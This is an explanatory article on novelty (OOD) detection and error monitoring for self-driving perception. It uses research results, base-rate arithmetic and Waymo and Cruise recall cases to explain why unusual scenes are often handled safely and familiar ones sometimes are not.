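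Newer work compares novelty scores with monitors that developers train on a model's past errors. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) studies a lidar detector on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 short drives. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) studies one model that maps lanes and another that plans the car's path. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) studies people a model missed in everyday photographs, which aren't driving data but involve the same kind of error.

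| Source | What counts as an error | AUROC, novelty scores | AUROC, best trained monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yatbaz and colleagues | Detector misses a road user ahead | 0.617 | 0.704 |
| Advani and colleagues, lanes | Lanes are off by more than 0.5 m on average | 0.636–0.729 | 0.825 |
| Advani and colleagues, planning | Path is over 2 m from the human driver's on average, or hits another road user when the human's did not | 0.500–0.526 | 0.900 |
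| Zimmermann and colleagues | Detector misses a person | 0.525–0.543 | 0.929 |

The comparison is not quite fair, because the trained monitors learned from labelled examples of errors and the novelty scores did not. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this about their own comparison. The 0.900 for planning is also partly circular, because the monitor receives the planned path as input and the error is defined by that path. When Advani and colleagues instead predicted whether the path would touch the edge of the road, which depends on a map the monitor did not receive, the same inputs gave 0.818.

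Novelty was somewhat useful for predicting lane errors. The best novelty score flagged 16% of frames, and the average lane error was 0.66 metres in those and 0.47 metres in the rest. Novelty was no use for predicting planning errors. Disagreement with the human driver depended heavily on the shape of the road, and curves are a familiar sight. The planned path ended more than a metre to one side of the human's in 52.5% of cases on sharp curves, compared with 24.7% on nearly straight roads.

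Confidence predicted errors well on single-object photographs, but in the lidar study, where the error was a missed object, its AUROC was 0.436, worse than chance. A missed object may leave no box whose confidence can be checked. Yatbaz and colleagues also suggest that frames with errors tend to contain more objects, so the highest confidence score in them is often very high.

Even the best monitor in that study would be hard to use for triage, the sorting of flags by what to do about them. Of the 6,019 frames in the test set, 918 contained a missed road user. To catch 95% of those, the monitor also had to flag 76% of the other frames. About 870 (18%) of the roughly 4,740 flagged frames would then contain a missed road user, compared with 15% of frames picked at random.

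A good AUROC does not guarantee a low error rate. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, trained four lidar networks to find cars and used low confidence across the four as a measure of doubt. They set a threshold in clear weather so that at most 10% of the accepted detections in an average frame would be wrong. In one of their tests, that share was 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain, although AUROC rose from 0.844 to 0.856. The score separated correct detections from wrong ones about as well in rain, but a larger share of the detections were wrong before the threshold was applied.

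That result treats every frame as independent, even though frames half a second apart are not. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, they had too little data to tell whether the threshold still held in rain. Their method needs about 370 independent recordings to show that an error rate is below 1%, even if none of them contains an error, and the data reserved for this test included only 9 to 12 daytime drives in rain.

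### A million scenes

In an example with illustrative numbers, a fleet records 1,000,000 scenes, and the perception model makes an error in 1,000 of them. An OOD detector flags 30% of the scenes with errors and 1% of the rest.

| | Error | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 9,990 | 10,290 |
| Not flagged | 700 | 989,010 | 989,710 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Errors occur in 300 of the 10,290 flagged scenes (2.9%) and 700 of the 989,710 unflagged scenes (0.07%). A flagged scene is therefore about 41 times as likely to contain an error as an unflagged one. However, 97% of flagged scenes contain no error, and the detector misses 70% of the errors.

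These figures are compatible because errors are so rare. One percent of a very large number of error-free scenes is many more scenes than 30% of a small number of errors. In general,

precision = rπ / (rπ + q(1 − π))

where π is the share of scenes with an error, r is the share of those that the detector flags, and q is the share of error-free scenes that it flags. If 15% of scenes contained an error, as in the lidar test set, the same detector would have a precision of 84%. A precision measured on a test set rich in errors therefore says little about a fleet. With errors in one scene per thousand, the detector would have to cut its false flags from 9,990 to 300 before even half of its flags were errors.

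The flags are still useful, although reviewers can't treat the unflagged scenes as safe. A random sample of 10,290 scenes would contain about 10 errors, and reviewers find 29 times as many by checking the same number of flagged scenes.

The example is also optimistic in assuming that the detector flags scenes with errors at 30 times the rate of other scenes. In the lidar study, the novelty score flagged 66% of the frames with errors and 50% of the others, a ratio of only 1.3, though a stricter threshold might have given a better ratio. Finding the share of a real fleet's flags that are benign requires reviewing them, not just arithmetic.

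### Novelty or errors?

Researchers disagree about whether to judge a detector on how well it finds novelty or how well it finds errors. Guérin and colleagues favour errors. They regard novelty as a proxy for errors, and an unnecessary one when labelled datasets make errors easy to count. *OODBench* (2026), a set of tests for models that combine images and text, reports that much of the field has moved the same way. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested nine detectors on 13 network designs and found that many modern detectors had no practical benefit for finding either new classes or errors. They also responded more to covariate shift than to new classes, so a fleet using them would get more flags for costumes than for dogs.

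The first argument for using novelty is that a model cannot correctly label objects from new classes. A Cityscapes model has no label for a dog, for example, so every correct detection of the dog as novel is also a correct detection of an error. Evaluations based on errors can miss these cases. Yatbaz and colleagues counted misses among eight kinds of road user, so a frame in which the object detector ignores a dog in the lane would count as error-free. A test can only count errors on things its labels include, but an OOD detector is supposed to find the objects nobody thought to label.

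Some inputs that the model gets right may also be worth flagging. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a correct prediction under covariate shift may be a coincidence and is therefore not trustworthy. For example, a model might label a person in costume as a pedestrian only because the person is on a zebra crossing. This worry is reasonable for a single image, but it is weaker if the model has tracked the same person through fifty frames and several changes of background, which can usually be checked in a fleet's logs.

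Others would reserve OOD detection for new classes and expect models to cope with covariate shift. Li and colleagues tend to agree for mild shifts, where they think many users would rather have a model that generalises than one that raises an alarm. A detector that reacts to a model's loss of confidence at dusk becomes less useful as the model gets better at driving in that light.

A more practical advantage of novelty is that it needs no record of past errors. A monitor trained on errors learns the kinds already found and may do less well on others. When Zimmermann and colleagues moved from ordinary photographs to cartoons, sketches, bad weather and other unfamiliar styles, their trained monitor's score fell from 0.929 to 0.803, while the best novelty score rose from 0.543 to 0.689. The trained monitor was still clearly better, but the gap had shrunk by more than two-thirds. Novelty also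 helps with choosing training data, since even the best detectors make naive mistakes on rare objects, as Jiang and colleagues at Waymo noted.

For triage, errors are a better measure than novelty, because a review team has to know how many errors its flags catch and how many they miss. But the tests have to include objects outside the model's classes. Guérin and colleagues recommend adding OOD examples to tests of error detection, which they say researchers rarely do. On a road, that would mean labelling any object in the lane, such as a dog or a mattress, and counting an error when the model reports nothing there.

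## Why are many unusual scenes handled correctly?

Five mechanisms can keep an unusual scene from becoming a hazard, and more than one may be at work in the same scene.

### Features that survive the change

A model interprets an unusual scene correctly if the features it relies on are largely unaffected by what makes the scene unusual. In the two-feature example, the costume mostly affected colour, while the model relied on shape. A real pedestrian in costume usually still stands upright and moves at walking pace.

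In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how well planners drive when only the appearance of a scene changes. They used an image generator to restyle each of 2,304 recorded scenes in ten ways, including heavy snow, sunset, dust and digital noise. The road layout and the other vehicles stayed in place, so the right path did not change. Three planners that turn camera images directly into a path lost between 5.8% and 10.1% of their overall score on styles that were new to them. The score combines collisions, lane keeping, progress and comfort.

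Wang and colleagues reasonably call these planners fragile, although the planners kept about nine-tenths of their score. One planner's score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell only from 97.8 to 94.7 out of 100, but its shortfall from a perfect score more than doubled. A planner could get this average by driving normally in most restyled scenes and very badly in a few. In one snowy scene, the same planner chose a path into the kerb.

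### A second training set

Developers usually build a perception model on a pretrained backbone, the large part of the network that turns pixels into features, which has already learned from general images. A fleet's logs may contain no camels while the backbone's training images contain thousands. A camel is then novel relative to the logs, and an OOD detector fitted to those logs may flag it, but the network may already have features that separate the camel from the road behind it.

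Wang and colleagues gave their three planners a frozen backbone, DINOv3, which had been trained on a very large collection of images without labels, and trained only the later layers on driving data. The planners' scores then fell by only 0.7% to 1.0% on the restyled scenes. Training the original planners on five other restyled appearances had helped less, with scores falling by 3.1% to 5.3%. In a further test with a smaller DINOv3, training the backbone on driving data as well increased the drop from 2.2% to 7.5% and did not improve scores on the original versions of the same scenes. Fine-tuning the backbone on a fleet's own logs can therefore undo some of the benefit.

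*The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from a contest in labelling every pixel of a street scene. One team trained two networks of the same size on the same Cityscapes images. The test images included night, rain, artificial lens flare and pasted-in objects. The overlap between predicted and labelled regions averaged 66.5% for the network with DINOv2, an earlier version of the same backbone, and 44.9% for the one pretrained on ImageNet. The DINOv2 network also separated unknown objects from known ones better, with an AUROC of 0.949 against 0.865.

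Neither comparison shows that the backbones had trained on anything like the test scenes, because the training methods differed as well as the images. The advantage is also inconsistent. In *U-SEG* (2026), a DINOv2 backbone did worse than a basic ResNet-50 on Cityscapes, despite many attempts to improve it, but a small DINOv2 backbone easily won on a more varied dataset. *U-SEG* says the likely reason is that Cityscapes has too little variety.

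### Something solid is there

A vehicle can avoid an object without identifying it. A program can group the lidar points above the road into an obstacle and leave the class blank. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, has a separate perception layer, the "Remainder Explainer", for objects that don't fit a category such as car or pedestrian. An earlier post by Aurora (2021) gives the example of something tumbling out of a flatbed truck. A driver may not recognize the object but can still see that it might land in the lane.

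*LOC* (2025) argues that detecting unknown objects matters more in driving than classifying objects in detail. It also argues that training on long lists of categories teaches a model how the known classes relate to each other but does little to help it find unknown objects. Results from *CODA* (2022) support the second point. None of the object detectors it tested, including one designed for unknown classes, could consistently find the novel objects in 1,500 unusual road scenes. Those detectors are now old, but their failures are a reason not to assume that a detector will at least draw a box around a strange object.

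Lidar also has a gap close to the ground. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, an engineering review found that the robotaxi's sensors had detected the first collision. The woman was then no longer in view of its lidar object detection, and a wheel ran over her before the car stopped. The software misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car dragged her while trying to pull over. The recall notice from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes the same danger for any pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

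Lidar may also miss thin barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* covers Waymo vehicles that hit chains, gates and similar barriers without injuring anyone. The report lists no cause, so the lidar may have detected the barriers and a later stage failed.

### Maps, tracking and memory

A car can drive correctly even when its perception model misses something. If the model misses a cyclist for a tenth of a second, tracking software can estimate the cyclist's position from the last known position and speed. A detailed map can supply the location of a lane edge covered by snow or a permanent sign hidden behind a parked van. Tracking assumes that the cyclist is still moving as before, and the map assumes that the road has not changed since the last survey.

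Roadworks can make a self-driving car's map out of date. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that six Waymo vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in April 2026. The following month, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The official defect description does not list maps as a cause, only that the software failed to recognise the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Still, a map that shows the ramp as open cannot correct a camera model that misses the closure sign, and part of Waymo's remedy was to identify planned construction zones better in advance. A map also cannot supply the current state of a traffic light, which became a problem when signals went dark in San Francisco.

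### A coarse answer is often enough

The planner does not use everything in the perception model's output. Write π for the planner's rule, which turns a description of the scene into a path. If y is the correct description and ŷ is the model's, the error makes no difference to the driving when

π(ŷ) = π(y)

A model with no class for parade floats may label one "truck". If it gets the position, size and speed right, the car brakes as it would have with the correct label. The flagged scene contains a perception error, but a reviewer who looks only at the driving will find nothing wrong.

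A coarse label is not enough when two things that share it need different responses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo vehicle that, on 20 April 2026, detected water it might not be able to cross on a road with a 40 mph limit. The vehicle slowed down but kept going. Slowing down is a good response to a large puddle but not to a flood, where a car can lose control. As an interim remedy for this weakness in the driving software, Waymo used weather-related restrictions and map changes to keep its vehicles away from roads at risk of flooding.

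### Unusual vehicles

General obstacle detection and coarse labels both help with odd vehicles. A street sweeper or hay wagon is large and solid, and it usually moves in the direction it faces. The planner can predict its motion reasonably well from the label "truck".

The prediction fails if the vehicle moves in some other way. In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo vehicle approaching from behind hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the danger to a wrong prediction of the towed vehicle's motion.

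Such an error can be large. Suppose, as an invented example and not a reconstruction of Waymo's error, that a vehicle moves at 10 metres per second while its body points 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. A program that predicts it will go where it points will misplace it sideways by 20 × sin 20° ≈ 7 metres after two seconds, or about two lane widths. The second collision shows that one strange object can cause several cars in a row to fail, because cars that run the same software share its weaknesses.

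### Costumes and clothing

Costumes usually leave a person's outline and movement intact, and lidar still detects a person-sized object. Waymo (2019) published camera footage of people in inflatable dinosaur costumes in Arizona and wrote that its system recognises when something strange is going on. This is the company's account of its own product, and it includes no error rate.

Emergency braking tests come closer to a measurement, although they vary ordinary clothing instead of costumes. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three small SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk at night. All three used cameras, and two also had radar. The mannequin wore black, white, a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints.

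The Subaru hit the mannequin in 2% of its trials, the Honda in 84% and the Mazda in 88%. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the mannequin with reflective strips, though both had braked in some trials when it wore plain black. The strips help human drivers because they make the movement of a body easy to recognise. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the cars' software may have interpreted the strips as separate pieces. If so, the strips made the person brighter but broke up the shape that the software needed. The Subaru's results show that such failures aren't inevitable, although each car had at most three trials per combination of clothing, street lighting and direction of crossing.

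AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) found a similar split in four newer cars. By day, the cars avoided 95% of collisions with a mannequin in high-visibility clothing. At night, the effect of the same clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Clothing that is harmless by day can be a triggering condition at night, so a reviewer cannot mark "unusual clothing" as benign for all conditions. High-visibility clothing is also common at roadworks, so a car that fails to detect it may be failing on something familiar.

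### Graffiti and damaged signs

A stop sign with graffiti on it is still red and eight-sided, so a model may recognise it by its colour and shape. The sign may also be marked on a map. Many commercial cars also have software that, once it recognises a sign, keeps the result until the car has passed, even if later camera frames are unreadable.

Security researchers tested deliberately altered signs on commercial cars and found that the alterations worked much less often overall than they had expected. They identified sign memory as a potential major reason. Earlier studies had mostly counted how often a recognition model failed on individual images. When the researchers used measures that accounted for memory, some of their results contradicted those studies' claims.

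Suppose a camera records 20 frames of a damaged sign and the model has a 10% chance of reading it correctly in each frame. If the frames were independent, the chance of at least one correct reading would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, and a model with memory needs only one. But memory also preserves mistakes. If the model has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a sign in each frame, the chance of at least one false sign in 20 independent frames is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. Both figures would be lower in practice because consecutive frames look much alike. A developer can require several matching readings before storing a sign, which reduces false signs but makes damaged ones easier to miss.

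OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) describes how Jason Carr, who makes online videos, got Waymo vehicles to stop by wearing a shirt printed with a stop sign. Stopping was the cautious response, though it can still disrupt traffic. A map of permanent signs would not be enough to tell real signs from fake ones, because road workers and school crossing guards carry real stop signs that no map includes.

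There is much less evidence on unintentional damage. Researchers at SeoulTech, a university in South Korea, suggest that natural wear could also mislead recognition systems, according to Imaging and Machine Vision Europe's *Worn traffic signs pose risks for vision-based driving systems*. A low success rate for deliberate alterations does not show how often systems misread faded or scribbled signs, which are far more common.

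### Night, rain and other odd lighting

Darkness has little effect on lidar, which supplies its own light, or on maps, which need none. A camera model has to rely on whatever features remain visible. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five camera-based object detectors only on clear daytime scenes and tested them in four other conditions. The table gives the percentage of clear-weather accuracy the detectors lost, as a range across the five.

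| Condition | All classes | Cars | Pedestrians | Trucks | Buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0–3 | 0–11 | 9–13 | 0–12 | 0 |
| Snow | 16–24 | 0–0.5 | 1–11 | 24–40 | 45–66 |
| Rain | 19–35 | 6–15 | 21–27 | 2–39 | 51–68 |
| Night | 50–63 | 22–34 | 35–49 | 73–91 | 77–88 |

None of the four conditions appeared in the training data, but fog barely reduced the detectors' overall accuracy, while night reduced it by more than half. Knowing that a condition is new is therefore little help in predicting how much accuracy will drop. The drop also depends on the object. At night, every detector kept more than 65% of its accuracy on cars but lost most of it on buses and trucks.

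The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, partly because the night images contained only 57 buses and 22 trucks, and the fog images only 23 buses. The test images also came from a different dataset, with different roads and cameras. Wang and colleagues criticise comparisons of this type because they don't show how much of the loss is due to the weather. Their restyled scenes avoid that problem, but a generated snowstorm may differ from a real one.

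A fleet that drives at night will have night scenes in its training data, so darkness alone should not make a scene novel to its models. Emergency braking at night has also improved, from avoiding none of the pedestrian collisions in AAA's 2019 tests to avoiding 60% in 2025. The systems tested in 2025 still failed to avoid 40% of these collisions, even though darkness is an everyday condition.

### Correct by luck, or with help

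A good outcome does not show which mechanism produced it or whether it would happen again. Even if a car handles ten similar scenes without an error, its true error rate could be as high as 26%, because a model that fails that often would get through ten independent scenes about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). One benign flag is much weaker evidence than ten scenes without an error.

One mechanism can also hide the failure of another. In 2024, a Waymo vehicle hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* lists three conditions necessary for such a collision: the pole stood within the road's boundaries with no hard road edge mapped in front of it, the perception system gave it a low damage score, and it lay in the vehicle's intended path. Where the map included a hard edge, the car could give a pole the same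 low score without hitting it. ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates* reported that Waymo corrected both weaknesses with new software for poles and a map update that added the missing edges.

Suppose, for illustration, that the perception system underrates one pole in 100 and the map lacks an edge at one pole in 100. If the two faults are independent, both occur at one pole in 10,000. The map then compensates for 99 of every 100 perception errors, so a team that reviews only the driving will see almost none of them. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a newly installed pole may be missing from the map and also look unlike the poles in the training data. The two faults would then coincide at more than one pole in 10,000.

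A team can look for hidden errors by replaying a flagged scene in simulation with the map edge or the lidar points removed. If the planned path then runs into the pole, the original drive was safe only because of the data they removed.

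## Why do familiar-looking scenes cause errors?

Errors in familiar scenes have four main causes: exposure, ambiguity, confident mistakes between known classes, and meaning. "Meaning" covers scenes in which every object is ordinary but the arrangement changes what the car must do. Exposure explains why most errors occur in ordinary scenes but, unlike the other three causes, doesn't explain why any particular error happened.

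### Exposure

Let ν be the share of scenes that are novel, eₙ the error rate in those scenes and e_f the error rate in familiar ones. Novel scenes produce most of the errors only if

eₙ / e_f > (1 − ν) / ν

If 1% of scenes are novel, they have to be more than 99 times as error-prone as the rest to account for most errors. Suppose, hypothetically, that the model makes an error in 2% of novel scenes and 0.1% of familiar ones. Across a million scenes, it would make 200 errors in novel scenes and 990 in familiar ones, even though an error is twenty times as likely in a novel scene.

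NHTSA (2025) opened an investigation based on one media report about a Waymo vehicle in Atlanta that did not stay stopped for a school bus. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo later linked 12 traffic citations from the seven weeks between 25 September and 14 November 2025 to one software fault. At that mileage, this is about one citation per 1.2 million miles, or a century of driving at 12,000 miles a year. The true number of violations was presumably higher, since the earliest one that Waymo knows of led to no citation.

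### Ambiguity

A familiar object can be hard to perceive because the sensors receive too little of it. For an object of width w and height h at distance d, the number of lidar points is roughly

N ≈ wh / (d²α²)

where α is the angle between neighbouring beams in radians. Take an invented lidar whose beams are 0.2 degrees apart in both directions. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 1.7 metres tall returns about 700 points at 10 metres, 28 at 50 metres and 7 at 100 metres. If a parked van hides four-fifths of the person at 50 metres, about 6 points remain.

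Thin objects have the same problem at closer range. At 20 metres, this lidar's beams are 7 centimetres apart, so a taut chain across a driveway can lie between two rows. This may explain some of Waymo's collisions with chains and gates, of which there were at least 16 between December 2022 and December 2024. However, the recall report published by NHTSA attributes them to how the software either detected the object or responded to it.

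In the extreme case, the hazard is hidden and the sensors receive no signal from it. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle struck a child who ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. The scene was normal for a school morning. NHTSA (2026) notes that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

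The Santa Monica case may not have involved a perception error. In a hypothetical example, a child running at 3 metres per second comes into view 1.5 metres from a car's path and reaches it in half a second. A car moving at 10 metres per second travels 5 metres in that time, but it needs about 6 metres to stop even if it brakes hard immediately. At 5 metres per second, it could stop in less than 2 metres. Even if the faster car detected the child perfectly, it could not stop in time, so it would need to slow down beforehand. In Santa Monica, the reasons to slow down were the school, the time of day and the parked SUV, so the case also belongs partly under meaning. NHTSA opened an investigation, and the cause is not yet settled.

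A per-object novelty score can flag some half-hidden objects, but only if the perception model draws a box around them. If a child behind an SUV returns only six lidar points, the model may not draw a box, and then the child gets no score.

### Confident mistakes

A model can also have a clear view of an object from a class it knows and still give the wrong answer with confidence. Wrong labels in the training data are one source of such mistakes, but only some wrong labels do this. Suppose there are two classes, pedestrian and post, and labellers swap them at random in a share η of cases. If p is the true probability that an image shows a pedestrian, a well-trained model with plenty of data learns

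p′ = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p)

As long as η is below one half, p′ is above 0.5 exactly when p is. Random slips therefore make the model less confident but leave its answers unchanged.

Systematic labelling mistakes do change the model's answers. If labellers treat 90% of people crouching beside parked cars as part of the car, the model learns to do the same, with about 90% confidence. Such images are common in the training data, so their novelty scores are low. If the same labellers prepared the test set, the tests will count most of these errors as correct. Automatic labelling makes systematic mistakes more likely, because a program tends to repeat its errors. In the Waymo experiment on rare objects, any systematic mistakes by the automatic labeller would have ended up among the familiar objects.

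Misleading correlations also cause errors. Suppose a training set has 1,000 images of a person with a bicycle, and the person is riding it in 980 and pushing it in 20. A model that reports "cyclist" whenever it detects a person and two wheels is right 98% of the time, and training will do little to improve on that. If the model then labels someone pushing a bicycle across the road as a cyclist, the planner may predict that the person will be 10 metres farther along the lane in two seconds, when they will actually be about 3 metres farther across it.

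A per-object novelty score catches few of these mistakes. It can help when the object is unusual for the class the model assigned, which is the idea behind recent work on silent failures. But the crouching person is typical of what the model has learned to label as a car, so the score would stay low.

Waymo's collision with a utility pole in a Phoenix alley may be an example, since wooden poles are familiar objects. The filing doesn't explain the pole's low damage score, so wrong labels and misleading correlations are both guesses at the cause. According to NHTSA, such a collision also required that nothing else the car would have avoided stood near the pole. The plainer scene was therefore more dangerous in this case, because an extra bin or parked car beside the pole could have prevented the crash.

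### Meaning

Ten traffic cones stacked on the shoulder require nothing of a driver. The same ten cones in a diagonal line across a lane mean that the lane is closed. Suppose a detector scores each cone separately and gives the scene the highest of the ten scores. Moving the cones changes neither the individual scores nor the highest one, and adding or averaging the scores makes no difference either. No threshold can then flag the closed lane and pass the stack. (In practice the image around each cone includes some road, so a little of the arrangement may affect the score.)

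A density score for the whole scene can register the difference. If a scene contains objects o₁ to oₙ, its novelty is

−log p(o₁, …, oₙ) = −Σ log p(oᵢ) − log [p(o₁, …, oₙ) / Π p(oᵢ)]

The sum measures how unusual the objects are individually. The expression in square brackets compares how often they appear together to how often they would by chance. A per-object score leaves out this comparison.

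Suppose that cones stand directly ahead of the car in 5% of scenes and that the car is on a freeway in 20%. If the two were independent, they would coincide in 1% of scenes, with a novelty of 4.6. But most cones ahead of a car are on city streets. If cones ahead on a freeway occur in only one scene in 10,000, the novelty is 9.2. The object-by-object sum would still be 4.6. (These figures are invented.)

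### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's 2026 recalls seem to involve failures of this kind. The evidence is biased because it comes from Part 573 recall reports, which manufacturers write and NHTSA publishes.

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Thirteen incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area led to it, and 12 of them happened on either 19 April or 18 May. The filing does not identify the sites. If several cars came to the same closure, the 13 incidents would amount to far fewer independent failures.

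The filing did not establish whether the main fault was in recognition or in priorities. The Washington Times (2026) published a passenger's account of a car that faltered at a merge and then sped down a construction lane. That would be consistent with misplaced priorities, but a passenger cannot tell what the software had recognised.

Waymo's remedy addressed both possible faults. According to NHTSA's amended report, the new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Remote staff could also do more to help a car that had entered one. By 29 June, every Waymo vehicle capable of driverless operation had the update.

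The incidents resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the recall documents that eight occurred between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. The new recall, 26E086, covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire driverless fleet. We can't tell from these incidents whether the June update helped, because nobody has published how many closures the cars passed correctly before or after it.

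California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents the department cited. In one, three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. These are probably the same three cars listed in the recall documents for 9 November. In the other, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were conducting a traffic break on Highway 280.

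In the manoeuvre Hogan describes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic behind it, usually so that crews can clear debris or a crash ahead. Hogan was confused the first time, but slowed down and stayed back. According to Rivers, the Waymo vehicle briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

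In a single camera image, a traffic break may look like just a patrol car with its lights on and a lane change, both ordinary sights. The patrol car signals drivers to stay back by how it moves over several seconds, so even a detector that scores whole images could miss the signal unless it scored sequences of them.

### Police hand signals

The other November recall also covered 4,488 vehicles, but it followed a collision, unlike the recall for the freeway incidents. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Reuters reports that a Waymo vehicle had followed an officer's directions at an intersection, and that something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo completed a software update on 6 November, about two weeks before it announced the recall.

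This case involves both meaning and ambiguity. An officer's raised hand overrides a green light, and the order to stop still holds when a truck passes between the officer and the car. Tracking software may estimate where the hidden officer is standing, but the car also has to store the order. Press accounts describe cars that did not stay stopped. The software may have recognized the signal and then lost the order, or it may have misread the signal in the first place, and the accounts do not establish which.

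A per-object detector would have had little to flag, because police officers are people in dark clothes and intersections are common. The detector also can't score the officer at all while something blocks its view of them.

### School buses

Waymo's December 2025 recall of 3,067 vehicles is the clearest case of software responding wrongly to a familiar object. Waymo designs its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Cars with that release would stop, or begin to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, but would sometimes then drive on because the software calculated that they might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo knew of no collisions from this.

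The cars had evidently recognised the bus, since they were already yielding to it. The August release had changed the software, but the road was the same. A novelty score that compares camera images with the perception model's training data would have given the same bus the same score before and after that release, if the perception model stayed the same. Waymo found the fault through the cars' behaviour, while its engineers were analysing a rise in the number of cars that passed school buses with the stop arm extended.

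Prediction may not fully explain the errors, however. Waymo finished installing its fix on 17 November 2025, but most of the incidents investigators identified happened after that date (NHTSA, 2026). The agency has opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to find out why (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Either the fix was incomplete or the later incidents have another cause. If that cause is in perception, the case for calling this a failure of meaning is weaker.

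### Familiar objects, unfamiliar scenes?

No public document gives novelty scores for any of these scenes, so we can only infer from how common the objects are that they were familiar to Waymo's models. This inference is weaker for some objects than for others. Cones and school buses are common, but a ramp closure sign may be rare in the training data, and Waymo wrote that its cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" the signs they passed. A per-object detector might have flagged such a sign if the software had found a sign there to score.

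Whether a scene-level detector would have flagged the closures depends on how it summarises the scene. Ten distant cones, each 20 by 40 pixels, cover 8,000 pixels, or 0.4% of a two-megapixel image, so a score based on features averaged over the whole image would mostly reflect routine road, sky and traffic. A detector that used a list of objects and their positions would be more likely to flag the closures. Checking for conflict between the cones and the map, rather than for novelty, might work better still, because cones across a lane that the map shows as open contradict the map however often they occur.

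Roadworks may also have been familiar at every level. A fleet that covers millions of miles a week passes many of them, and Waymo may have trained its models on thousands. In that case a scene-level score would have been low too, and the fault would lie mainly in the planner's priorities, which a novelty score for camera images does not measure. Or the planning may have been sound and the map out of date. Waymo's changes to both recognition and priorities suggest that it found both at fault or could not rule out either.

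Waymo had known since April that closed freeway lanes were a problem, so by October it didn't need a detector to discover this. It also already knew that school buses were a problem after the first fix. A flag can bring a scenario to a team's attention, but the team still has to repair the software.

The last column of the table is inference. The others follow Waymo's filings and the press reports.

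| Recall | Objects involved | Reported fault | Novelty score that might flag it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | Closure signs, cones | Recognition, priorities or both | Scene; perhaps the sign itself |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Closed lanes, road workers' equipment | Not specified; remedy in progress | Scene |
| Police hand signals, November 2026 | Officer at an intersection | Car did not stay stopped; officer hidden for a time | Sequence of images |
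| School buses, December 2025 | Bus with lights flashing or stop arm out | Prediction of what other vehicles intended | Probably none |
| Utility pole, June 2024 | Wooden pole in an alley | Low damage score and missing map edge | Probably none |
| Towed pickup, February 2024 | Tow truck and pickup | Prediction of the pickup's motion | Object or scene |

### The towed pickup

Unusual objects do cause crashes. Two Waymo vehicles in Phoenix hit a towed pickup that did not follow the tow truck's track because the wheels on its rearmost axle were turned. The tow truck was also driving improperly, going straight along a shared turn lane. Waymo called such a configuration "exceptionally rare" in the report published by NHTSA and recalled 444 vehicles. People build OOD detectors for cases much like this.

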